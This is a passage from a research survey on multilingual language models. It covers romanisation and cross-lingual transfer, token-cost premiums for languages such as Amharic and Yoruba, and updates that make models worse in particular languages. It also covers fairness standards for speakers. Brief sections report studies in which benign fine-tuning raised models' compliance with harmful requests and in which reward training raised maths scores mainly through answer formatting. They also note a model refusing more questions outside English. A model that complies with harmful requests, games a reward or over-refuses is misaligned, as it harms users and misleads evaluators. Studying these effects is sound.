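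An experiment in its appendix suggests that this route matters more when a model depends on it. The researchers trained small models, each on one pair of languages, and measured transfer between the two. Each cell below gives the overlap, then the transfer score on *MASSIVE*.

| Pair | Native script | Romanised | IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 0.149 / 58.8 | 0.154 / 57.8 | 0.059 / 33.2 |
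| Russian and Polish | 0.066 / 49.0 | 0.200 / 61.0 | 0.104 / 48.0 |
| Tamil and Malayalam | 0.004 / 21.3 | 0.195 / 57.3 | 0.127 / 50.0 |
| Hindi and Urdu | 0.007 / 3.0 | 0.066 / 4.0 | 0.243 / 40.0 |

Within each pair, transfer was generally better when the languages shared more tokens. The larger models had labelled examples in every language, so they needed transfer less. The comparison is rough because the overlap figures come from the eight-language tokeniser and each score is the best of several runs.

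Romanising barely helped with Hindi and Urdu, although their speakers can understand one another. Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels, and a tool that converts letters one by one can't restore them, so the same word often looks different in the two languages. Converting both to IPA avoids much of this problem because IPA represents pronunciation. Putting two languages in the same script therefore isn't enough if they still spell the words they share differently.

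The effect of romanising also depends on when it is done. When the researchers pretrained a model on native scripts and romanised only the fine-tuning data, the largest model scored 57.1 on *MASSIVE* in Hindi, compared with 84.7 when the data stayed in Devanagari. The same approach raised the English-only GPT-2 Large's average over the eight languages from 45.0 to 60.9. Romanising helps when a model doesn't know the original script but hurts when it does, as with Mingrelian. Developers therefore can't expect to improve an existing multilingual model simply by romanising its input.

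### Harmful influence and the choice of letters

Bringing languages closer together could also increase interference between them. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* trained small models on another language before adding English, then tested whether each model preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs of English sentences. Placing a translation before each pair corrected some wrong answers but also introduced new errors.

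The researchers repeated the experiment with romanised Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai. Helpful and harmful changes both became more common, but only the increase in helpful changes was statistically significant. With only seven languages, the test could easily have missed a real increase in harmful changes.

Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, found no sign that romanisation added interference when they trained one model on six high-resource languages. Romanising the text lowered the model's average score from 76.9 to 75.8, mostly because of Chinese and Japanese, which also did worse when each had its own romanised model. The other four languages, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, didn't improve either. They are at most distantly related, so they have few shared words that a common script could make look alike.

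Most of these experiments used uroman, a general tool that converts almost any script into plain Latin letters. Zhang (2026), in *Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, compared it with the Common Turkic Script, which is based on a 34-letter Latin alphabet designed for Turkic languages. Turkish *bir* and Kazakh *бір* both mean "one" but share no characters. Either system can make such links visible by putting both words in Latin letters.

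Uroman merges the Turkish vowels *ı* and *i*, which the Turkic script keeps apart. It also writes Kazakh *ы* as *y* and Turkish *ı* as *i*, although these vowels often descend from the same sound. The Turkic script writes both as *ı*.

Zhang trained word representations on 11 Turkic Wikipedias, with one version in the Turkic script and one in uroman. The two versions did about equally well at finding names, with average scores of 82.4 for the Turkic script and 82.5 for uroman. For parts of speech, uroman did better in Azerbaijani (77.2% to 74.4%), but the Turkic script did much better in Uyghur (76.7% to 65.3%), where no labelled Uyghur examples were used.

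In both languages, the system that produced more short letter sequences in common with the other languages' training data worked better. This again suggests that shared strings help when labelled examples are missing. However, the study didn't include a matching test in the original scripts, so it can't show how much a common script helped overall. It also used fastText, which is much simpler than a language model.

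### What romanising destroys

Ebing and colleagues also trained a separate encoder for each of the six languages to measure how much romanising the text lowers performance. They compared native script with two romanisers. Uroman drops accents and tone marks, while UConv follows official schemes and keeps them. The table shows averages over the available tasks.

| Language | Native script | Uroman | UConv |
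|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |

Only Chinese and Japanese lost much. The Chinese for "All human beings are born free and equal" shows why:

- Original: 人人生而自由平等
- UConv: *rén rén shēng ér zì yóu píng děng*
- Uroman: *renrenshengerziyoupingdeng*

Uroman removes the tones and the boundaries between characters. UConv keeps both but still merges words that sound identical, such as *hú* ("lake") and *hú* ("pot"). Uroman also merges these with every word that has the same syllable in another tone, writing them all as *hu*.

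Japanese loses more than necessary in romanization because both tools give its Chinese characters Mandarin readings. The Japanese word for freedom, 自由, is pronounced *jiyū*, but uroman writes it as *ziyou*. A tool that used Japanese pronunciations might reduce the loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of switching to Latin letters.

Context can make up for some of the lost information. For Vietnamese, which already uses Latin letters, uroman removed the accents that mark tone, but the average score fell only from 82.0 to 81.9. For Chinese, UConv lowered the score only from 74.8 to 74.7 when the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. The score fell further, from 75.4 to 71.4, when the model had to find names, a task that gives it less context.

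A generative model's answers also have to be converted back to the original script, since someone who asks a question in Hindi usually expects an answer in Devanagari. If several native spellings have the same romanised form, the converter has to guess which one is correct. *One Form to Transfer Them All* compares romanised summaries with romanised references, so its summarisation scores don't include these errors. Jayakumar and colleagues describe a newer method that can restore the original text exactly, but it assigns letters using a compression code, so it probably loses much of the resemblance between related words that makes ordinary romanisation useful.

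### How much of the gap closes

The best figures come from four languages that the models in *One Form to Transfer Them All* weren't pretrained on: French, Bengali, Greek and Arabic. French is a useful comparison because it shares its script with English and Spanish, which were in the pretraining data. The table shows by how many points each of the other languages trailed French in the largest models, before and after romanising.

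| Language | *MASSIVE*, no labelled examples in the language | *MASSIVE*, after fine-tuning | XNLI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 32.6 → 13.1 | 8.4 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 2.6 |
| Greek | 24.5 → 25.0 | 6.1 → 4.4 | 3.9 → 5.5 |
| Arabic | 20.4 → 31.1 | 10.0 → 10.9 | 6.7 → 7.0 |

Romanising closed between a third and three fifths of the gap for Bengali. The Bengali script was new to the models, but they had learned Hindi, a related language, and romanising made the similarities between the two languages visible in the text.

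Arabic didn't catch up at all. The models' Urdu training data already included most of its letters, and none of the pretraining languages is closely related to it. After fine-tuning, its *MASSIVE* score rose from 57.5 to 64.7, but French improved more. Results were mixed for Greek, which has a distinctive script and no close relative among the eight languages.

These results fit a limited version of the script explanation, in which a different script matters most when it obscures a language's close relationship to another and the model was trained on little text in that language. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as differences in grammar, vocabulary or the amount of text. But the table has only one language of each kind, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

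The experiments also don't test factual recall, where the evidence for a script barrier is strongest and where more similar spellings of names might help more.

### The missing test of forgetting

No published experiment appears to have measured whether romanising reduces forgetting. The models in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* learn one language before another, which would suit such a test, but the researchers kept training on the first language to prevent forgetting. Lizzo and Heck tested romanised Hindi and Chinese, but they were deliberately deleting facts from models.

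Better transfer doesn't guarantee better retention, because the extra shared tokens could either protect a language during later training or cause the model to forget more of it.

Researchers could test this by pretraining separate models on native, romanised and ciphered text, then training each one further on Swahili and comparing how much Hindi and Spanish it forgets. If only the native-script model forgot more Hindi than Spanish, familiar letters would be enough to protect Hindi, which would point to the tokeniser. If the gap disappeared with romanised text but not with ciphered text, shared words would be the likelier explanation. If all three models forgot more Hindi, the cause would have to be something that rewriting the text doesn't change, such as the amount of pretraining text or the grammar.

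## What speakers of under-served languages pay and lose

An Amharic speaker may pay nearly seven times as much as an English speaker for the same exchange with a model, and wait nearly seven times as long. Speakers of under-served languages can also get worse or less safe answers after a developer updates a model and checks it only in English. The evidence comes from tests of tokenisers and models, so it shows what speakers are likely to experience, but not how much harm they have suffered.

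### Three audits of token costs

Most companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, so a high token premium means a higher price. Three audits from 2026 measured the premium in languages of Africa, Asia and South America.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenisers on about 1,000 parallel sentences in 19 African languages. A language's premium is the number of tokens it needs per word, divided by the number English needs. With the tokeniser of GPT-4o and GPT-5, the average premium was 1.76 for languages in Latin script and 7.08 for Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. It was 8.92 for text in N'Ko, a West African alphabet. The Ethiopic premium was much lower with Google's Gemma 4 (2.65) and Meta's Llama 4 (3.24). A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee a low premium. Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries and an N'Ko premium of 8.73, while Qwen 3 has 152,000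 entries and an N'Ko premium of 5.96.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted tokens in 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python programs. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English in GPT-4o, and about 4.5 times as many in two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest ratio of the five languages in GPT-4o, at 2.37. The texts keep programming terms in English, which lowers the ratios. Among the longer texts, the Bengali ratio was 1.50 overall but 1.79 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script. Speakers reviewed only the Bengali and Hindi translations.

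In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) ran seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Guarani, Quechua and Aymara, three Indigenous languages of South America, had premiums of 1.6 to 2.7 in the six general-purpose tokenisers.

All three audits include GPT-4o's tokeniser, so their results for it can be compared.

| Language | Somide | Roy and colleagues | Câmara |
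|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 7.36 | – | 6.76 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.37 | 3.14 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | – | 1.62 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | – | 1.42 |
| Tamil | – | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| Bengali | – | 1.56 | 1.69 |

Some of the differences come from the method. Somide compares tokens per word, while the other two audits compare tokens for the whole text. One Zulu word often translates several English words, so a Zulu translation has fewer words, and a count per word overstates how many more tokens it needs than the English. The reverse is probably true of Yoruba, which has many short words. For Amharic, Churchill and Skiena found a whole-text premium of 5.91 with the same tokeniser, compared with Somide's 7.36. Somide's method therefore exaggerates the gap between Ethiopic and Latin script, but the gap is large by either measure.

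Câmara's figures have problems too. They give Vietnamese a premium of 3.56 in GPT-4o's tokeniser, but Churchill and Skiena found 1.50. Câmara's Vietnamese premium is also 1.47 in Qwen 2.5's tokeniser but at least 3.5 in the other general-purpose tokenisers. The Vietnamese file could have caused this gap if it stores accents as separate characters and Qwen's tokeniser recombines them. The Yoruba figure might be too high for the same reason.

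Câmara also reports that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has lower premiums than every general-purpose tokeniser for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. But premiums are measured relative to English, and Tucano's are low partly because it uses many tokens for English. In Tucano, Portuguese text takes only 0.64 times as many tokens as the equivalent English text. If Tucano needs as many tokens for Portuguese as GPT-4o does, it needs about 1.8 times as many for English. Guarani would then take about 37% more tokens in Tucano than in GPT-4o, even though its premium is lower in Tucano (1.61, compared with 2.11). Câmara, whose company develops language models, declares a conflict of interest.

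### From a premium to price, waiting time and context

Suppose an advice service sends a model a question and some background documents, totalling 1,000 tokens of English, and receives a 500-token answer. The service pays $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the prices Somide used for GPT-5. The model writes 100 tokens a second and can take in 128,000 tokens at a time. The table compares this with the same exchange in Amharic, using Câmara's premium of 6.76. The last column reduces that premium to 2.27, in line with the difference Somide measured between Gemma 4's tokeniser and GPT-4o's, and keeps the other assumptions.

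| | English | Amharic, GPT-4o's tokeniser | Amharic, Gemma 4's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1,000 | 6,760 | 2,270 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 3,380 | 1,135 |
| Price of a million exchanges | $7,500 | $50,700 | $17,000 |
| Time to write the answer | 5 seconds | 34 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Usable context, in English tokens | 128,000 | 18,900 | 56,400 |

With less context, the model can use less of a conversation or a set of documents. An Amharic service that looks up crop prices and weather reports, for example, could give the model only about a seventh as much material as an English one.

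Some processing is the same in every language, which narrows the gap. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in English, the wait becomes 25 seconds for an English answer and 54 seconds for an Amharic one, a ratio of about 2 instead of 7.

The extra cost for short questions is small. Roy and colleagues put it at $0.18 per thousand Yoruba questions at GPT-4o's prices, counting only the tokens the model reads. It matters more to an organisation that serves many people. In Somide's example, a service with a million long exchanges a month on GPT-5 would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, though the Amharic figure is too high because of the count of tokens per word. The same Amharic service would cost $49,500 a year on Gemma 4, which uses a third as many tokens at a ninth of the price per token.

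African organisations also pay these dollar prices in local currency. According to Somide, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so the same bill became 51% more expensive in Nigeria.

Languages that cost more to use don't necessarily get worse answers. Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). Wolof, in Latin script, had a premium of 1.52 and an accuracy of 37.0%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and an accuracy of 59.3%. A better tokeniser would save Amharic speakers money, but Wolof speakers mainly need a model that is more accurate in their language. Amharic was the only one of the 15 in a non-Latin script, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of script.

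### Running a model offline

A school or clinic with an unreliable connection may want a model that runs on its own computer. Running it locally would avoid per-token charges and could keep data on the premises, but a high tokenization premium would still make the model run slower and use more memory.

The open models that Roy and colleagues tested have no usage fees, but they need almost three times as many tokens as GPT-4o for the same Bengali text. On a computer that generates 10 tokens a second, an explanation that is 200 tokens long in English takes 20 seconds in English and 90 seconds in Bengali. The Bengali version would take 31 seconds with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

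Newer open models make this choice less difficult. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have the same text vocabulary as GPT-4o, and Gemma 4 uses far fewer tokens for Amharic than either. But the smaller gpt-oss model has 20 billion weights, and the Gemma 4 versions Somide lists have 12 and 31 billion. To run such a model on cheap hardware, a community would usually have to store the weights less precisely, and Marchisio and colleagues found that this harms languages in non-Latin scripts most.

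A smaller model is easier to run but may be weaker in the language. This weakness also appears in smaller models that run only online. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba on a knowledge test is 98.5% of its English score, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%. In Spanish, the figures are 99.8% and 98.1%. A Yoruba speaker who chooses the smaller model therefore loses much more accuracy than a Spanish speaker does.

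### Updates that make one language worse

Suppose a developer tests a model in ten languages. An update raises the score by 3 points in nine of them and lowers it by 10 in Telugu. The average still rises by 1.7 points. If the developer doesn't test Telugu, the average rises by 3 points and the results don't show the loss. Losses in other languages can also go unnoticed when the developer tests a task only in English.

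Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, documented a loss of this kind in a model for English and eight Indian languages. They trained the model on mathematics, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice questions using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems, rose by 36.07 points. On questions whose answers come from a given passage, its F1 score rose by 11.71 points in English but fell by 19.32 in the Indian languages.

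Scores improved on 13 of the 17 tests that Raj and colleagues compare in detail. The four tests with worse scores were all in Indian languages, but scores improved on seven other tests involving those languages, so neither language nor script alone explains the losses. Raj and colleagues suggest that the training helped English broadly but helped Indian languages only on tasks similar to the ones it rewarded. They didn't test this directly.

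Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the model putting its final answer in the expected box more often, 91.6% of the time, up from 55.2%. Accuracy among boxed answers barely changed. The loss in Indian languages may also partly reflect the form of the answers, because F1 favours short answers that match the reference and gives correct but longer answers a lower score.

A second version, with Indian-language tasks and a reward for answering in the right script, recovered all four losses. But it scored about 13 points lower than the first version on a programming test and 14 lower on a test of general knowledge. On another test, the share of its output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, despite the reward.

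Continued pretraining can make a model worse at languages that developers leave out of the training data. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) tracked 22 such languages using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In one shared model, perplexity rose from 7.38 to 9.57 for Lithuanian, from 6.46 to 8.13 for Bulgarian and from 7.90 to 8.48 for Czech. The percentage increase was slightly larger for Lithuanian, which uses Latin script, than for Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic. The damage was avoidable, since another shared model ended up better than the original in all three languages.

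Training a model on an under-served language can also harm its performance in English. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports extreme losses in Qwen3 models on tasks with English content after reinforcement learning in Swahili, which uses the Latin script, or Telugu, which has its own.

Developers have no dependable shortcut for finding answers that an update has broken. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares old and new versions of models on six tests. Some answers changed from right to wrong even when average accuracy rose. The new model's confidence helped identify these answers in multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signals worked better for code and harder mathematics. The study doesn't compare languages, but it suggests that developers still need to test each language rather than rely on a general warning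 signal.

In the commercial *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Kwiecień (2026) had professional linguists rate eight models in eight languages. GPT-5 fell behind smaller models on several writing tasks where GPT-4o had been competitive, and it struggled most in Chinese and Polish. This study used harder tasks than the previous one, so GPT-5's lower standing doesn't prove that it writes worse than GPT-4o. In Kinyarwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 4.5 on several tasks, about the level of human writers, although the previous generation of models could barely produce coherent text in the language.

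These losses occurred while models were generally improving. In *M-GATE*, average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Bajpai and colleagues found that models with higher scores in a question's source language also do better in each of the other languages studied. Most speakers are therefore likely to benefit as models improve, but an update can still make a model worse in a particular language.

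### What developers publish

Someone who depends on one language would need scores in that language from before and after an update. Anthropic's November 2026 table covers four current models but no earlier ones, and only 14 languages besides English, although the test exists in 42.

The table also gives every score as a percentage of the same model's English score, which can hide whether a language's score rose or fell. In an October 2025 version of the page, Anthropic listed Swahili at 89.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 87.1% for its successor, Sonnet 4, while Hindi rose from 94.2% to 95.8%. If the English score stayed the same, Swahili got worse, but if the English score rose from 80 to 84, for example, Swahili improved from 71.4 to 73.2.

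Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the test changes. The highest Yoruba figure Anthropic listed rose from 80.3% in June 2026 to 98.5% in November, but the company had switched to a different version of the test, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from better models.

In its safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI compared several models in five African languages. On one test, the Amharic score was 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.7% for GPT-4o mini.

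Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) note in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that no major provider publishes a complete list of the languages its models support. They instead asked five leading models, wording the question in 20 ways. Llama 4 Maverick's answers listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages, depending on the wording, so users can't find out by asking the model either.

### Harmless fine-tuning and safety

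Fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses, even when the training examples have nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of the examples matters. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless requests and answers in English and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on one language at a time.

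Before and after tuning, they gave each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the tuning language. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of three models complied with.

| Model | Tuned on | English requests | Requests in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
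| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After training on the same Hindi examples, Gemma complied with harmful requests in English much more often, and Qwen much less often. Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may have deteriorated rather than become safer.

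Safety checks in English alone give too little assurance. Tuning the larger Gemma model, which has 4 billion weights, on English examples hardly changed its response to harmful English requests. After tuning on Portuguese examples, the model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A developer who tuned and tested it only in English would have had no reason to expect this increase.

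Script doesn't appear to predict the pattern, although Hawkins and colleagues didn't test it directly. Large changes followed tuning in both Portuguese and Hindi, and their direction depended on the model. The team did test the amount of data available in each language, which correlated with the change in compliance in only two of the six models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, and only for requests in the tuning language. In those two models, compliance rose more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, possibly because a model with a poor command of a language is less able to give a harmful answer in it.

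Safety training can also weaken a model more in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests reduced its fluency and correctness more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Training on a balanced set of languages preserved correctness in low-resource languages better than training on English alone.

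### Failures in schools, searches and everyday tasks

*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) compares models on tasks such as tutoring and giving feedback. They did best in English and generally struggled with tutoring in Czech and Telugu. The Czech tutor switched between formal and informal speech so often that it became distracting. Czech, like English, uses Latin letters, so sharing a script with English didn't ensure good tutoring. The models are now old, and the study tested them with a simulated student, so it doesn't show how much real pupils lost.

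Access to information can also depend on the language of the question. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models on notable events around the world. For 10 of 16 countries, accuracy differed by less than 3% between English and the local language. Accuracy was much lower than in English for Amharic and for Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea written in Latin script. One model was less accurate outside English largely because it refused to answer more often.

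Mukherjee and colleagues tested language models in 203 languages and found that they typically responded to more than 94% of requests, even when the result was a poor translation, a program that didn't work or text in the wrong language. People who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but someone who can't read the language of a translation has no easy way of knowing that it is wrong. The team used machine translation for the prompts, which may have caused some of the failures.

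Errors matter more when a model can act for its user, for example by sending messages or changing a calendar. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, failure rates were higher outside English than in English, by 17.0 percentage points for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.1 for Kimi 2.6 and 9.3 for GPT-5.4. Agents taking too many or too few actions accounted for the largest share of the increase, followed by unsatisfactory written replies. Errors in quantities and categories hardly increased. Bad translations of the tasks caused some of the extra failures.

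None of these studies shows that a model's forgetting of a language has harmed the people who speak it. They document poor performance in particular languages, which could harm people who rely on the models for schoolwork, information or services, but they don't show that forgetting caused it. A model that tutors in Telugu may do badly because it never learned enough Telugu, or because a later update damaged what it had learned. Finding out which would require an earlier version's results on the same lessons. Raj and colleagues report benchmark results from before and after training, but no evidence about the people who used the model.

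## What fairness to speakers would require

An update to a multilingual model can help speakers of one language and harm speakers of another. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks developers owe speakers. Four answers recur in the research: the most benefit overall, priority for the worst-served speakers, equal prices, and control by the language's speakers.

In a hypothetical example, an update raises a model's score from 80 to 82 in a language with 900 million speakers and lowers it from 60 to 50 in a language with 30 million.

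| Measure | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Average over speakers | Rises by 1.6 points |
| Average over languages | Falls by 4 points |
| Score of the worst-served language | Falls by 10 points |

The first figure is (900 × 2 − 30 × 10) / 930. A developer who weights results by number of speakers would release this update, but one who weights languages equally or gives priority to those served worst would not.

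### Counting speakers or counting languages

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put both averages into one formula:

M = Σ nₗ^τ uₗ / Σ nₗ^τ

Here nₗ is the number of people who speak language l, and uₗ is the system's score in that language divided by the best possible score. When τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, which is called the demographic view. When τ is 0, every language counts equally, which is called the linguistic view. Values of τ between 0 and 1 are compromises between the two views.

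In the invented example, the update raises M if τ is above about 0.47 and lowers it if τ is below that. Choosing τ is a moral decision, so the right value can't be derived from the formula. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), which applies the measure to Indian languages, sets τ at 1 because it aims to measure the benefit to all speakers.

The choice also determines which languages should get attention first. Counting speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish because even a small improvement reaches a huge number of people, although current systems already serve these languages fairly well. A compromise favours languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba. Counting languages favours those of small communities, such as North Sami in Scandinavia and Warlpiri in Australia.

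Weighting languages only by their number of speakers may mean that a small language never becomes a priority. Giving every language equal weight instead makes each speaker of a language with 300 speakers count 100,000 times as much as each speaker of one with 30 million.

Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that systems with the same score may not be equally useful to everyone. A single score per language can also hide differences between its speakers. In their data, question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya.

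Averages don't show how unequal the scores are, so *GlobalBench* (2023) also reports a Gini coefficient. But equality is a poor goal by itself, because cutting the larger language's score from 80 to 60 would have made the two languages in the example equal without helping anyone.

### Priority to the worst-served language

When no model is best in every language, researchers usually prefer the one with the highest average score. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, object that researchers rarely justify this preference. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they propose the max-min rule, which selects the model whose lowest score is highest. If two models tie, the one with the higher second-lowest score wins, and so on.

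They applied the rule to published results for several encoders. The table compares XLM-R with MMTE, an encoder taken from a translation system. Each cell shows the average over languages, then the lowest score in any language.

| Task | XLM-R | MMTE |
|---|---|---|
| Marking parts of speech | 72.6 / 15.9 | 72.3 / 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 / 31.9 | 58.1 / 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 / 1.3 | 58.3 / 3.9 |

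XLM-R has the higher average on all three tasks, but the max-min rule selects MMTE. For parts of speech, choosing MMTE lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the lowest score by 27. For names, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the lowest score from 1.3 to 3.9, which is still too low to be useful. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining unusually low scores before applying the rule, since an unreliable test set may be the cause.

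They also argue that the rule is prudent when nobody knows how much weight each language deserves. Whatever the weights, a weighted average can't fall below the lowest score, so raising that score improves the guaranteed minimum. They don't demand equal scores, because training data are so unequal that requiring them could mean choosing a model that is worse overall.

Some critics of multilingual models take a different view of inequality, which Choudhury and Deshpande describe in terms of luck and work. On this view, gaps between languages are acceptable only if they reflect the work people have put into a language, for example by labelling data. A model trained on English does better in Dutch than in Japanese by luck, because Dutch is more like English. Any loss caused by script alone would also be unfair. But how much work people put into a language is partly luck too. Blasi and colleagues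 found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of users did.

The max-min rule considers only the lowest score, so it can favour an update that lowers the score of another language. Suppose the smaller language in the example had started at 95 and fallen to 85. The larger language would then have the lowest score, which would rise from 80 to 82, so the rule would favour the update despite the smaller language's 10-point loss.

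### Equal price for equal content

Research on token premiums implies another standard, that the same content should cost the same in every language. Applying it requires texts with the same meaning, which is why Câmara used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But two Brazilian Portuguese translations had premiums of 1.15 and 1.22 with the same tokeniser, so a pricing rule would have to allow for differences of that size.

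The extra computing that Amharic text uses justifies at most the part of the premium that would remain with a well-designed tokeniser, because the developer chose the tokeniser. This holds even if customers should pay for the computing they use.

Equal prices don't guarantee equal quality. Meister cites a study by Ali and colleagues (2024) in which equal token counts did not reliably predict how well a model performed. The update in the invented example would meet the equal-price standard even though it made answers worse, because people would pay the same as before.

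### Control by the community

The first three standards assume that people want the service. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) questions this for Indigenous languages. Organisers of a 2019 conference at UNESCO in Paris had warned that languages without such technology would be used less and less. Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada, told the conference that the task was to maintain Indigenous languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view". At an earlier meeting in Australia, Callum Clayton-Dixon, an Anaiwan man, said that "you don't revive a language with an app".

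Bird's standard is self-determination, meaning that communities should decide whether they want technology for their language and what it should do, and should keep authority over their recordings and texts. Bird would judge a project partly by how much of its funding goes to Indigenous participants and whether they can maintain the results after the project ends. Bird also points out that researchers have not systematically tested whether language technology helps endangered languages survive.

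*Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) distinguishes about 500 languages with institutional backing, such as standard spelling and formal education, from the other 6,500 or so, which are mainly oral. Speakers of these oral languages generally use a more widely known language with outsiders. Bird argues that developers should build speech recognition and translation for these contact languages, including local varieties such as Aboriginal English.

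The term "low-resource" hides this distinction. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) quotes a complaint that the term covers both Tamil, with 75 million speakers and a written tradition thousands of years old, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. Tamil speakers may reasonably expect the services that English speakers have, while a small oral community may have other priorities.

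This view conflicts with counting languages equally. Under the linguistic version of Blasi and colleagues' formula, Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language, is among the highest priorities for development. Bird would first ask Warlpiri speakers what they want. If they don't want a chatbot in Warlpiri, its absence isn't unfair to them, though poor recognition of the English they speak might be. Blasi and colleagues don't present their measure as a substitute for studying what each group needs.

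Community control has its own difficulties. Bird, who isn't Indigenous and doesn't claim to speak for the communities, warns that "No community speaks with a single voice", so outsiders can end up siding with one faction. It is also unclear who could consent for a language with 30 million speakers. And if developers needed permission to use a community's texts, they might have even less text in languages that already have little. A supporter of self-determination would accept that loss, but someone who wants the highest possible scores might not.

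### Whether losing a service is worse than never having it

The averages and the max-min rule depend only on final scores, so a language that fell from 60 to 50 counts the same as one that has always scored 50.

There are good reasons to treat making a model worse in a language differently from failing to improve it. People come to rely on a service. A clinic that uses a model to answer questions in Telugu may have stopped paying for an interpreter, while a clinic that never had the model still has its interpreter. Users may also keep trusting answers that have become worse. Many would judge a developer more harshly for making these people's situation worse than for failing to improve it.

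People who never had a usable service may need help more than people who lost part of a good one. Strong protection against losses also favours the languages that models already serve best, because performance in those languages has the furthest to fall.

Giving losses extra weight doesn't necessarily change the verdict. If each lost point counts k times as much as a gained one, the speaker-weighted result in the example is

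(900 × 2 − 30 × 10 × k) / 930

This becomes negative only when k is greater than 6, so someone who counts speakers equally and thinks a loss is twice as bad as a missed gain would still release the update.

A stricter rule would forbid any update that makes any language worse, but it would also block many updates that help most people. Choudhury and Deshpande consider a model ideal if it does at least as well as its rivals in every language, but such models are often unavailable. The encoder Unicoder had the highest average on seven of the nine tasks they compared, yet it matched or beat its rivals in every language on only three.

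Developers can often avoid the dilemma by keeping the old version available. In the example, speakers of the larger language would get their 2 points and speakers of the smaller one would lose nothing. This is the most important practical difference between forgetting and poor coverage, because improving poor coverage takes new data or training, whereas the model that worked before the update already exists. The developer would pay to run and maintain two versions, and people using the old one would miss improvements in other areas. Still, keeping it available until the developer repairs the loss seems a modest thing to ask.

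### Asking speakers to change script

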